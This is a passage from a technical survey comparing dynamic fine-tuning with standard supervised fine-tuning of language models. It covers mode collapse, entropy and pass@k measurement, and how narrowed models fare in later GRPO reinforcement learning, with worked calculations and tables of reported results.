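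Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same equation in RL, where a policy maximizes its expected reward, Σ pₐrₐ, and rₐ is the reward for outcome a. Replacing the rewards with data frequencies gives DFT's average objective. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a rate of p₁d₁ − p₂d₂, where d is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. A more likely outcome gets a larger multiplier, which makes it more likely still and increases its multiplier again. They argue that this loop is part of the objective, so more exploration only delays the collapse.

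The claim that the loop operates even if all rewards are equal is overstated. Every d is then zero, so the exact equation predicts no change in the probabilities, although chance differences between samples could still favor one outcome. The loop does appear when two outcomes share the highest reward and a third has a lower one. Both of the better outcomes then gain probability from the third, and whichever was already more likely extends its lead.

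To keep RL from concentrating on one outcome, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its probability. When the rewards are the data frequencies, this turns the rate pₐ(qₐ − m) into qₐ − pₐ, which is the standard SFT update. Wu and colleagues regarded this same factor, 1/π, as the flaw in SFT and canceled it. The strong pull toward unlikely tokens that worried them therefore also keeps the model's probabilities at the frequencies in its data.

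Sinha and colleagues tested the remedy on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. A policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, while one trained with the corrected version found all four. Both policies learned from rewards rather than examples, so the test is stronger evidence for the equation than for any claim about supervised fine-tuning.

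Self-reinforcement is easiest to see when the training data already match the model's probabilities. Suppose that, in both, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Under standard SFT, the average push on every logit is zero. DFT raises the logit of "all" by 0.048, lowers those of "your" and "that" by 0.027 and 0.020, and hardly changes that of "the".

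*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) gives a test for whether such shifts raise or lower entropy. Raising one token's logit lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ, and raises it if the probability is below. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect. The threshold here is about 0.30, so raising the logit of "all" and lowering those of "your" and "that" each reduce the entropy. DFT therefore narrows this distribution even though the examples match it exactly.

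The same reasoning applies to rejection sampling, where a model trains on its own correct solutions. Standard SFT tends to preserve the balance among those solutions, whereas DFT shifts it toward the most common approach.

### What a single position leaves out

These calculations assume that the same contexts appear repeatedly in the data. But when each problem has only one written solution, most positions have only one continuation, and both losses have the same optimum, a probability of 1 for that token. If each position had separate logits, standard SFT would narrow the model at least as much as DFT, because it would also push unlikely target tokens toward a probability of 1.

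The two losses would still differ in speed. With two possible tokens and a single example, standard SFT takes 1.8 times as long to raise the target token's probability to 0.5 from 0.01 as from 0.1. For DFT, starting from 0.01 takes about eight times as long as starting from 0.1. For a very unlikely token, the blended target that Xie and colleagues describe is almost identical to the model's current distribution.

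Measurements by Li and colleagues fit this account. They computed the average probability of the training tokens after fine-tuning. In mathematics, where the tokens were likely from the start, the α = 1 loss produced a higher average than standard SFT. In the figfont puzzles, where the starting probabilities were around 0.01, standard SFT produced the higher average, even though the α = 1 loss directly maximizes it. This suggests that training with the α = 1 loss had stalled near the starting point.

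Slow learning alone would leave the probabilities of unlikely tokens unchanged. DFT can suppress these tokens because a neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters, so an update at one position affects predictions at others. For example, a dataset might contain inequality problems with one written proof each, where 60% of the proofs begin by squaring both sides and 40% begin with a substitution. Until the network learns which problems call for which opening, it makes similar predictions for all of them and behaves somewhat like the two-token example, with pooled frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4. Under DFT, training on a proof whose squaring step the model already favors also makes substitution less likely on the other problems.

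If the network learns to tell the problems apart, it stops pooling their positions, and each position again has a single continuation. How far the two-token result applies therefore depends on how much a network pools similar positions, which the equations do not determine.

Wu and colleagues found evidence of such effects when they compared the probabilities of training-set tokens before and after fine-tuning. Standard SFT raised probabilities fairly uniformly, mostly among the less likely tokens. DFT raised some and lowered others, leaving more tokens in both the highest and the lowest probability ranges. Neither loss can lower the target's probability at an isolated position with one example, so the decreases must come from updates at other positions or from contexts that recur with different continuations.

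The tokens in the lowest range were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Wu and colleagues see this as a benefit and compare it to teaching students concepts rather than the use of connectives. But these words are so frequent that they would probably dominate any such list, so their presence does not show that rarer, more consequential tokens stayed out of that range. The RL methods in the comparison produced a much milder form of the same polarized pattern.

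A single example also doesn't show how common its continuation is. Sabbaghi and colleagues treat each response in the data as one draw from an unknown population of good responses. In their analysis, the best update sets the model's probability for a response to the rate at which an expert would produce it. If experts use a substitution 40% of the time and the model already does so 90% of the time, one more example of substitution should make the model less likely to use it. Neither SFT nor DFT can lower that probability from a single example of substitution. Standard SFT corrects the imbalance over many examples because it pushes underused tokens up more strongly than overused ones, but DFT has no such correction.

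### How small shifts compound

A modest change in probability at each step can remove a whole solution from the model's effective support. Suppose a less common solution depends on three choices, and the model makes each with a probability of 0.2. The combined probability is 0.008, so the solution appears in about 40% of sets of 64 samples. If fine-tuning lowers each probability to 0.05, the combined probability falls to 0.000125, and the solution appears in fewer than 1% of such sets.

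| | Each choice at 0.2 | Each choice at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.8% | 0.0125% |
| Chance of at least one in 16 samples | 12% | 0.2% |
| Chance of at least one in 64 samples | 40% | 0.8% |
| Samples needed for an even chance | 87 | About 5,500 |

The probability of each of the solution's three choices falls by a factor of four, so the solution becomes 64 times rarer. A solution with ten such choices would become about a million times rarer.

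If the model has only one alternative at each of the three steps, the same shift raises the probability of the usual solution from 51% (0.8³) to 86% (0.95³). Single-attempt accuracy rises sharply on problems where that solution is correct, but where it is wrong, the model repeats the mistake on most attempts and almost never produces the alternative. The same shift can therefore raise average accuracy and make the model lose rare solutions.

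The multiplication matters when every wording of a solution requires the same unlikely decision, such as trying a proof by contradiction.

### Drift and polarization in a medical model

Wang and colleagues tracked these changes during training in their PriFT study. They used DFT to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset. As training went on, they compared the model's probability for each response token in 64 examples not used in training with the original model's probability for the same token.

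Most of the change came early. The correlation between the original and current token probabilities soon fell to around 0.8, for both their values and their rank order, and the average absolute difference rose to about 0.18. That difference then stayed roughly constant. DFT uses the current probabilities as weights, so for most of the training run its weights differed substantially from the model's original probabilities.

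A drop in correlation shows that the probabilities changed but not in which direction, so Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into five equal groups by original probability and tracked each group's median. The medians of the groups that started highest rose rapidly toward 1, and the median of the lowest group fell toward 0. Wang and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

This result is more informative than the correlations for two reasons. First, the groups moved apart, whereas randomly scrambling the probabilities would have moved groups chosen for their extreme starting values toward the middle. Second, the examples were new to the model, so the fall in the lowest group cannot reflect a failure to memorize particular answers. Training on other examples had made these tokens less likely, as expected from the argument about shared parameters. However, these are group medians,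 so some initially unlikely tokens may have become more likely.

Under standard SFT, the probabilities of the favored tokens moved less sharply toward 1, and those of the least likely tokens fell less. Since the two runs used different loss functions, the comparison supports the view that the weighting amplifies a tendency of standard SFT. The evidence comes from one model and a small medical dataset, though, and the model's initial confidence is a less reliable guide in medicine than in mathematics.

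They also tested whether the drift makes the probabilities less useful as weights. They trained several models with DFT on different numbers of examples, froze each one, and used its probabilities to weight the training of a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 other examples. Weights from the untouched original gave the best accuracy. Weights from a model trained on only 2,000 examples gave clearly lower accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the frozen model had been trained on more examples, eventually dropping below that of weights that changed during training. DFT had apparently damaged the information in the probabilities, so keeping the weights stable was not enough to make them good. Standard SFT did less damage in the same test.

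Hu and colleagues observed similar concentration when they tracked next-token distributions during fine-tuning. DFT quickly moved nearly all the probability to the top-ranked token, while standard SFT left it more spread out. Entropy fell sharply under DFT, and the model moved farther from its starting point than under standard SFT. These results fit their theory but don't confirm its prediction that probability will eventually concentrate on the most common token in the data. In a short training run, the top-ranked token may simply be the one the model ranked highest before fine-tuning.

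### Drift away from the original model

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that DFT moves a model unusually far from its starting point. The distance was measured with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, which is zero when the models agree exactly. When LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned on medical questions, its KL divergence from the original model grew much larger with DFT than with standard SFT.

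Their explanation is a feedback loop across examples. As some examples become more likely, they receive more weight, and training focuses on a shrinking part of the dataset. Statisticians call this a fall in the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information. If 10 of 100 examples have a weight of 1 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 12.

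This theory applies most directly to a version of DFT that gives each response a single weight. The version used in practice weights each token separately, so the model still learns from the likely tokens in an example that has a few unlikely ones. It learns little from the unlikely tokens, which are where an unfamiliar fact or an unusual step would appear.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy, in percent, on three medical tests. The original model scored 31.38.

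| Training examples | Standard SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 33.14 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 38.06 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT left the model worse than before training. The updates therefore did some harm, because weak updates on unfamiliar facts could explain a failure to improve but not a drop below the starting score. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the drift, and adding a KL divergence penalty to DFT raised the score to 42.03. With 100,000 examples, DFT overtook standard SFT even without the penalty, although its loss reinforces the model's preferences, so the damage depends on the amount of data.

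KL divergence is also an indirect measure of narrowing, because a model that learned several new ways to answer would move away from its original distribution too. The polarization that Wang and colleagues found is closer to the mechanism in the two-token example, but it concerns the probabilities of tokens in reference answers, not the range of solutions the model can still produce.

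## Measuring diversity, and what fine-tuned models show

Researchers have to sample a model's responses and compare them to find out how many solutions it can still produce. They use several methods, which can give opposite results for the same model.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the entropy of a model's next-token distribution, averaged over every position in a text. Models are easy to compare when the text is a reference solution, because they are all evaluated on the same contexts. If each model generates its own text instead, the average reflects the contexts that model actually reaches, but these differ between models.

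Average token entropy is a poor guide to how many different solutions a model produces. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a 500-token proof except one, where it chooses between two methods with equal probability. Its average entropy is 0.0014 nats per token. A second model always uses the same method, but at 50 positions in a proof of the same length it picks at random among "so", "thus" and "hence". Its average entropy is 0.11 nats per token, about 80 times as high.

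Raising entropy doesn't necessarily produce more solutions. In an experiment reported in *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), adding an entropy reward to the SFT loss made the model's distributions more spread out but did not improve pass@32. The reward applied equally at every position, including those where only one token makes sense.

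### Comparing whole responses

Researchers can also compare complete responses. One way is to use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A higher average similarity between a model's responses indicates less diversity. But solutions to the same problem share most of their vocabulary, so the average may barely change even when the solutions use different methods.

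In mathematics, counting different final answers is easier. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. However, three different ways of reaching the right answer count only once, and a model can get a high count by making many different mistakes.

Some researchers therefore discard the wrong responses and measure the variety among the correct ones. A common measure is distinct-3, the share of three-word sequences in the pooled responses that are distinct. It changes with the wording, even when the reasoning stays the same. For simple arithmetic problems, the sequence of operations in each response describes the method more closely.

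### How pass@k works

Pass@k does not measure differences in wording or method. If a single response to a problem is correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice, p is unknown. A researcher draws n responses, finds that c are correct, and could simply use c/n in place of p. The result would be too low on average, because the formula is curved and overestimates of p don't cancel out underestimates. The standard estimator, which goes back to OpenAI's Codex study, avoids this bias by considering every possible set of k responses out of the n:

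pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of sets with no correct response. If 2 of 16 responses are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. Using 2/16 as p would give 0.41.

When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise. A Pass@16 score from 16 samples is therefore the share of problems with at least one correct response, and a single lucky response can raise it. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, one such response adds 3.3 percentage points.

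Pass@k can distinguish models that have the same accuracy on a single attempt. For example, one model might solve every problem 30% of the time, while another always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Model that solves every problem 30% of the time | Model that always solves the same 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.30 |

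*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as an upper limit. If m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rates across problems, average pass@k is at most 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2). Both models in the table have m = 0.7, but v is 0 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The limit is exact for two attempts. For 16 attempts it is 0.997 for the first model and 0.94 for the second, but the second model's true score is 0.30, so here the limit shows the direction of the effect but greatly understates its size.

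Pass@k can thus fall because the model has become less accurate in general or because its successes have become concentrated on fewer problems. If pass@1 holds steady or rises while pass@k falls, a general loss of accuracy cannot be the cause.

### Less varied answers with the same pass@k

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the formula for pass@k on a single problem depends only on p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. A model that solves a problem half the time by one method therefore has the same pass@k as one that solves it half the time by five methods.

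To look for this effect in real training, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Some copies were trained with GRPO and others with rejection sampling, which kept only the shortest correct response to each problem. They then sampled 32 responses to each of 100 new problems.

| | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy during training | −0.055 | +0.028 |
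| Change in different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Distinct-3 among correct responses | 0.436 | 0.512 |
| Pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| Pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| Pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |

In all three training runs, GRPO reduced entropy and the number of answers, while rejection sampling increased both. The correct responses were 15% less varied after GRPO. Yet pass@8 and pass@32 differed by less than half a percentage point, with GRPO slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on the other.

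Both methods solve nearly every GSM8K problem within 32 attempts, which could conceal a difference between them. Rath and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO led with one or two attempts, but from four attempts onward its lead was within the margin of error.

Much of the gap in the number of distinct answers came from accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers that can differ. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety was only 2 to 3%. Among correct responses, the gap was still 14% after they cut every response to the same length. But distinct-3 measures wording, so the models may have lost ways of phrasing a solution rather than ways of reaching it. The test could also have missed a difference of two or three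 points in pass@8 or pass@32. The results show that correct responses can become more alike while pass@k stays level, but not that GRPO removed any way of solving a problem.

### Standard SFT narrows models too

Several months before DFT appeared, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) saw standard SFT raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MATH problems to give the answer directly, without any reasoning. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after each pass over the training data.

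| Passes over the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Their explanation is overconfidence. As training went on, the model gave more and more probability to its most likely answer, which was often wrong, so further samples mostly repeated the same mistake. The easiest training problems contributed most. Training on them helped at first, but late in the first pass it made pass@256 worse.

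The experiment is an extreme case because a model that answers without reasoning is partly guessing, and thousands of attempts give it many chances to produce a plausible number. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on solutions with written reasoning, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one pass to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. The model's confidence also increased less than in the first experiment, as their explanation predicts.

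They tested the explanation more directly with a loss that limits confidence. It scales down each example's update more as the model's probability for the correct answer grows, the reverse of confidence weighting. In the version designed for 64 attempts, an answer that the model already gives 10% of the time receives less than 1% of its usual update. This loss preserved more solutions than standard SFT but lowered single-attempt accuracy. After five passes over the solutions with reasoning, pass@64 was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for standard SFT, and pass@1 was 7.8%, compared with 9.9%.

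Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for ten passes over rephrased school mathematics problems and sampled 100 responses to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The responses to each problem became more alike in their final answers, the arithmetic operations used to reach them, and their wording.

Its success rates also moved toward the extremes, with more problems that it almost always solved and more that it almost never solved. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 made the rates less extreme but lowered average accuracy. Many of the attempts were wasted because they repeated the same answers. The best pass@4 that Dang and colleagues obtained with ordinary sampling was 0.67, but they estimated that submitting the model's four most likely distinct answers would have given 0.83.

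The narrowing was milder in a larger model with more varied data. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 114,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME problems grew more slowly as training continued but did not fall. Both studies show that standard SFT can narrow a model considerably, and that the degree of narrowing depends on the examples and the length of training.

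### DFT and standard SFT on the same examples

Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of drift in a medical model appeared in the previous section, made the most detailed comparison. They trained several models for one pass over 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and sampled 16 responses per problem at temperature 1.0. They tested standard SFT, DFT, and a version of DFT whose token weights stay fixed at their starting values.

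The scores below are percentages averaged over five benchmarks. The last column, derived from the other two, shows roughly how many of the 16 responses were correct on problems the model solved at least once.

| Model | Training | Avg@16 | Pass@16 | Correct responses per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.95 | 64.12 | 5.2 |
| | Standard SFT | 23.54 | 55.52 | 6.8 |
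| | DFT | 35.89 | 53.86 | 10.7 |
| | Frozen weights | 39.65 | 68.62 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 29.87 | 66.40 | 7.2 |
| | Standard SFT | 23.22 | 55.03 | 6.8 |
| | DFT | 36.36 | 57.41 | 10.1 |
| | Frozen weights | 36.65 | 63.77 | 9.2 |

DFT made both models more accurate on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts per problem they solved fewer problems than before training. They had become more reliable on a smaller set of problems, as expected from the argument against confidence weighting.

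But most of the loss in Pass@16 also occurred without the weighting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 8.6 points after standard SFT and 10.3 after DFT. Qwen3-8B-Base lost more after standard SFT (11.4 points) than after DFT (9.0 points).

The small gap between the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B isn't reliable either. Over three training runs with different random seeds, Pass@16 averaged 55.29 for standard SFT and 55.02 for DFT, with standard deviations of about one point. Which method scores higher also depends on how DFT's weights are scaled. They are normally below 1, but when Wang and colleagues rescaled them to average 1 within each batch, DFT's Pass@16 rose to 57.81, above standard SFT's.

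The two models seem to have solved fewer problems after standard SFT for different reasons. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became slightly more accurate while its Pass@16 fell sharply, so its correct responses were concentrated on fewer problems. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy and Pass@16 both fell, while its number of correct responses per solved problem hardly changed. Standard SFT appears to have made this model worse at mathematics without making its outputs much less diverse. DFT avoided that decline in ability, so its Pass@16 could stay above that of standard SFT even if it reduced diversity more.

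Small tests also strongly affect these averages. The 30 AIME problems count as much as the 500 from MATH, and they account for 5.3 of the 8.6 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost under standard SFT. If each of the 1,517 problems counts equally, that model's Pass@16 is 67.6% before training, 64.8% after standard SFT and 62.7% after DFT. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures are 72.8%, 65.3% and 65.2%. The drop under standard SFT is still more than half the drop under DFT for both models, but DFT no longer has an advantage on Qwen3-8B-Base.

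Freezing the token weights makes a much larger difference. It raised Pass@16 above DFT's by 14.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.4 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. The two methods differ only in whether the token weights change during training, which suggests that recomputing them causes much of DFT's drop in Pass@16, and that favoring likely tokens doesn't necessarily reduce it.

### Other models and examples

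Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison on five more models. These are their Pass@16 scores:

| Model | No training | Standard SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.31 | 35.90 | 44.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 49.56 | 39.49 | 43.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 57.25 | 50.28 | 54.23 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 47.45 | 42.99 | 45.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.96 | 55.80 | 54.32 |

Across all seven models, including the two main ones, DFT had the higher Pass@16 on five. Its advantage in Avg@16 was far larger and more consistent, at 8 to 14 points on every model. An accuracy gain that large would normally raise Pass@16 clearly too, but on most of the models Pass@16 improved little.

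The training examples matter too. A relative of Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated the ScaleQuest-Math dataset, so its solutions suit that model better than those in NuminaMath. After standard SFT on 100,000 of these examples, the model's Pass@16 was 68.44, above its score before training. DFT reached only 62.72, although its Avg@16 was 3.5 points higher. With about 7,400 GSM8K examples, standard SFT did very badly, and DFT scored higher on both Avg@16 and Pass@16. DFT's narrowing is thus easiest to see where standard SFT does little harm, because where standard SFT damages the model, DFT's better accuracy can offset or outweigh the narrowing.

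Other confidence-weighted rules gave mixed results on the two main models. TALR, which raises the token's probability to a changing power, had Pass@16 scores of 58.06 and 59.18, both better than standard SFT. IDFT, which also takes entropy into account, had scores of 54.17 and 49.50, both worse than standard SFT. Both methods recompute their weights during training, so online confidence weighting doesn't always lower Pass@16 relative to standard SFT.

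### Higher accuracy but fewer problems solved

Two other groups ran similar comparisons with 10,000 NuminaMath examples. Yu and colleagues, in their work on probability and entropy, sampled 16 responses at temperature 1.0, while Hu and colleagues sampled 8 at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.8. The table shows averages over the same five benchmarks.

| Study and measure | Model | No training | Standard SFT | DFT |
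|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Pass@16 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 57.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, Pass@8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.1 | 57.5 | 49.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.3 | 56.3 | 58.5 |

All three groups found DFT behind standard SFT on the Qwen2.5 model and ahead on the Qwen3 model. The largest deficit, 7.7 points, came from the study with the most conservative sampling. We would expect this if DFT had made alternative solutions rare, because a low temperature makes rare tokens rarer and a top-p cutoff can exclude them. But that study also drew fewer samples, so temperature and top-p may not fully explain the larger deficit.

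The individual benchmarks show a more consistent pattern. On MATH and on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems, DFT had higher average accuracy than standard SFT but solved fewer problems at least once. This happened in all three studies and on both models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, Wang and colleagues reported these scores:

| Benchmark | Measure | Standard SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
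| MATH | Avg@16 | 54.17 | 68.55 |
| | Pass@16 | 89.00 | 84.80 |
| Minerva Math | Avg@16 | 17.26 | 27.55 |
| | Pass@16 | 50.74 | 42.65 |

A general loss of ability cannot explain this result, because accuracy went up. DFT must have made the model less likely to solve some problems that it could still solve occasionally after standard SFT. This is the best evidence in these studies that the weighting adds to the narrowing that standard SFT causes.

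Even so, some of the differences are small. The narrowest gap on MATH was 0.6 points, or three problems. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT was ahead of standard SFT on both benchmarks by both measures, perhaps because standard SFT worked so poorly there. All three groups used NuminaMath, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of examples.

### Entropy and longer runs of attempts

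DFT and standard SFT differ more clearly in token entropy than in Pass@16. Yu and colleagues measured token entropy on responses that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote to AIME problems at temperature 0.2. Standard SFT raised average entropy slightly above its level before training, while DFT lowered it more than any other method they tried.

Pass@16 on the same problems did not follow entropy. Standard SFT raised the model's entropy, but pass@16 fell from 23.3% before training to 10.0%. DFT produced the lowest entropy, yet its pass@16 was 16.7%, higher than after standard SFT. These percentages correspond to only 7, 3 and 5 solved problems, too few to rank the methods, but they illustrate why entropy cannot replace a count of solved problems.

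Wang and colleagues measured token entropy on 64 held-out reference solutions. After DFT, a large share of the tokens had an entropy close to zero. With frozen weights, more tokens kept a moderate or high entropy. Frozen weights also led to a higher Pass@16, so the two measures agree in this case.

They then increased the number of attempts to 64. DFT did well with few attempts, but its pass@k curve flattened sooner than those of the other methods, whereas frozen weights gave strong results throughout. A curve flattens early when the success rate on each problem is close to 0 or 1, because the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts and further attempts at the others rarely help.

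Even if the curve is flat, the model may still be able to produce some of the remaining solutions, but too rarely for them to appear in 64 attempts.

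## Why reinforcement learning needs varied attempts

A solution too rare to appear in 64 attempts is even less likely to appear in a GRPO group, which often has only 8 or 16 rollouts. Critics of confidence weighting have partly true reasons for concluding that a narrow model learns less from RL, but these are not enough to show that a narrower model will end up worse. They argue that GRPO learns only from groups that mix successes with failures, that RL can reinforce only what the model samples, and that training reduces entropy as it proceeds.

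### How often a group carries a signal

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate how often a GRPO group contains both successes and failures.

Suppose a correct rollout earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model solves a problem with probability p, and the g rollouts in a group are independent. If a share r of the group succeeds, the variance of the rewards within the group is r(1 − r). The average of r is p and the average of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the expected variance is

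p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. GRPO gets no signal from a group of g rollouts if they all get the same reward, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ. With eight rollouts, most groups provide no signal when p is below 0.083 or, by symmetry, above 0.917. The lower threshold is 0.159 for groups of 4, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32.

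| Success rate | Expected variance, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0017 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% | More than 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.042 | 34% | 96% |

At a success rate of 0.02, about one in seven groups of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. If fine-tuning lowers the success rate to 0.002, only about one in 63 does. Larger groups are more often mixed, but they don't reduce the total number of attempts needed to get a rare success. Eight groups of 8 and one group of 64 both make 64 attempts, so they are equally likely to include a success.

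In standard GRPO, the share of mixed groups matters more than the variance, because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. When one rollout in eight succeeds, its score is 0.875 above the average, and the division raises this to 2.65, so rare successes get large updates.

The success rate of 0.02 comes from one of Aphale and Liu's fine-tuned coding models at its worst point during RL. The formula implies that 85% of its groups then carried no signal. The model could still learn from the other 15%, and it later recovered part of the drop in its success rate, although Aphale and Liu call it effectively frozen. It had begun RL with a success rate of 0.187, at which only about 19% of groups would lack a signal. The formula therefore explains why a model improves slowly once its success rate is so low, but it doesn't explain why the success rate fell in the first place.

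### Success rates are not diversity

Like pass@k, the variance formula doesn't measure how many methods a model uses to solve a problem. Narrowing the model's outputs can even strengthen the training signal. If it raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.02 to 0.3, the share of eight-attempt groups that contain both successes and failures rises from 15% to 94%.

Average success rates also don't show differences between problems. Of the two models compared earlier, one solves every problem 30% of the time and the other always solves the same 30% of problems. With eight rollouts, 94% of the first model's groups are mixed and none of the second's are. In general, if success rates have mean m and variance v across problems, the average variance within groups of g rollouts is (m(1 − m) − v)(g − 1)/g, so any spread between problems weakens the signal. Aphale and Liu put the average success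 rate into their formula as if every problem were equally hard, so their figure of 85% is, if anything, too low.

Narrowing can increase this spread. Suppose two problems each have one plausible wrong answer, and the model answers the first correctly 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The table shows what happens as the answer probabilities become more extreme.

| Change to the answer probabilities | Success on the easier problem | Success on the harder problem | Average accuracy | Mixed groups of 8 |
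|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 94% |
| Squared and rescaled | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 74% |
| Raised to the fourth power and rescaled | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 23% |

Average accuracy stays the same, but three-quarters of the mixed groups disappear. Dang and colleagues saw success rates move toward the extremes in this way during long SFT. DFT's effect is harder to predict because DFT also raises average accuracy, which can turn all-failure groups into mixed ones. Pass@k isn't enough to determine that effect, so researchers would have to count the mixed groups directly.

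Developers can also choose problems to suit the model. Before their RL experiments, Wang and colleagues, whose entropy study appeared earlier, removed training problems that one of their starting models solved at most 1 time in 16 or at least 15 times in 16. Such a filter would leave a narrow model with fewer usable problems, but most of the remaining groups would still contain both successes and failures.

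GRPO and similar algorithms get no signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, but other RL algorithms can learn from a group of failures. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and didn't subtract the group average, so when all eight responses to a problem were wrong, training made all eight less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight responses had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

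### Solutions the model never samples

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem in each of about 20 passes over the data, or about 160 attempts in total. In the earlier example, a solution depends on three unlikely choices. If each choice has a probability of 0.2, the solution has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 160 attempts. If fine-tuning has lowered each probability to 0.05, the chance is only 2%. These figures assume that the probabilities don't change during RL, although success on other problems could make the same choices more likely.

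Dang and colleagues examined whether RL can restore lost variety. They used a bandit, a simplified problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, with several equally good options and one bad one. They proved that, with small enough steps, both GRPO and REINFORCE (a basic RL algorithm) eventually put all the probability on a single good option. One good option gets ahead by chance, and its lead grows because it is then chosen and rewarded more often.

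A penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents this collapse in REINFORCE but doesn't restore variety. Training then maximizes the average reward minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy and R is the reward. If two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, the first remains nine times as likely as the second, however long training continues.

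### GIFT's formal argument

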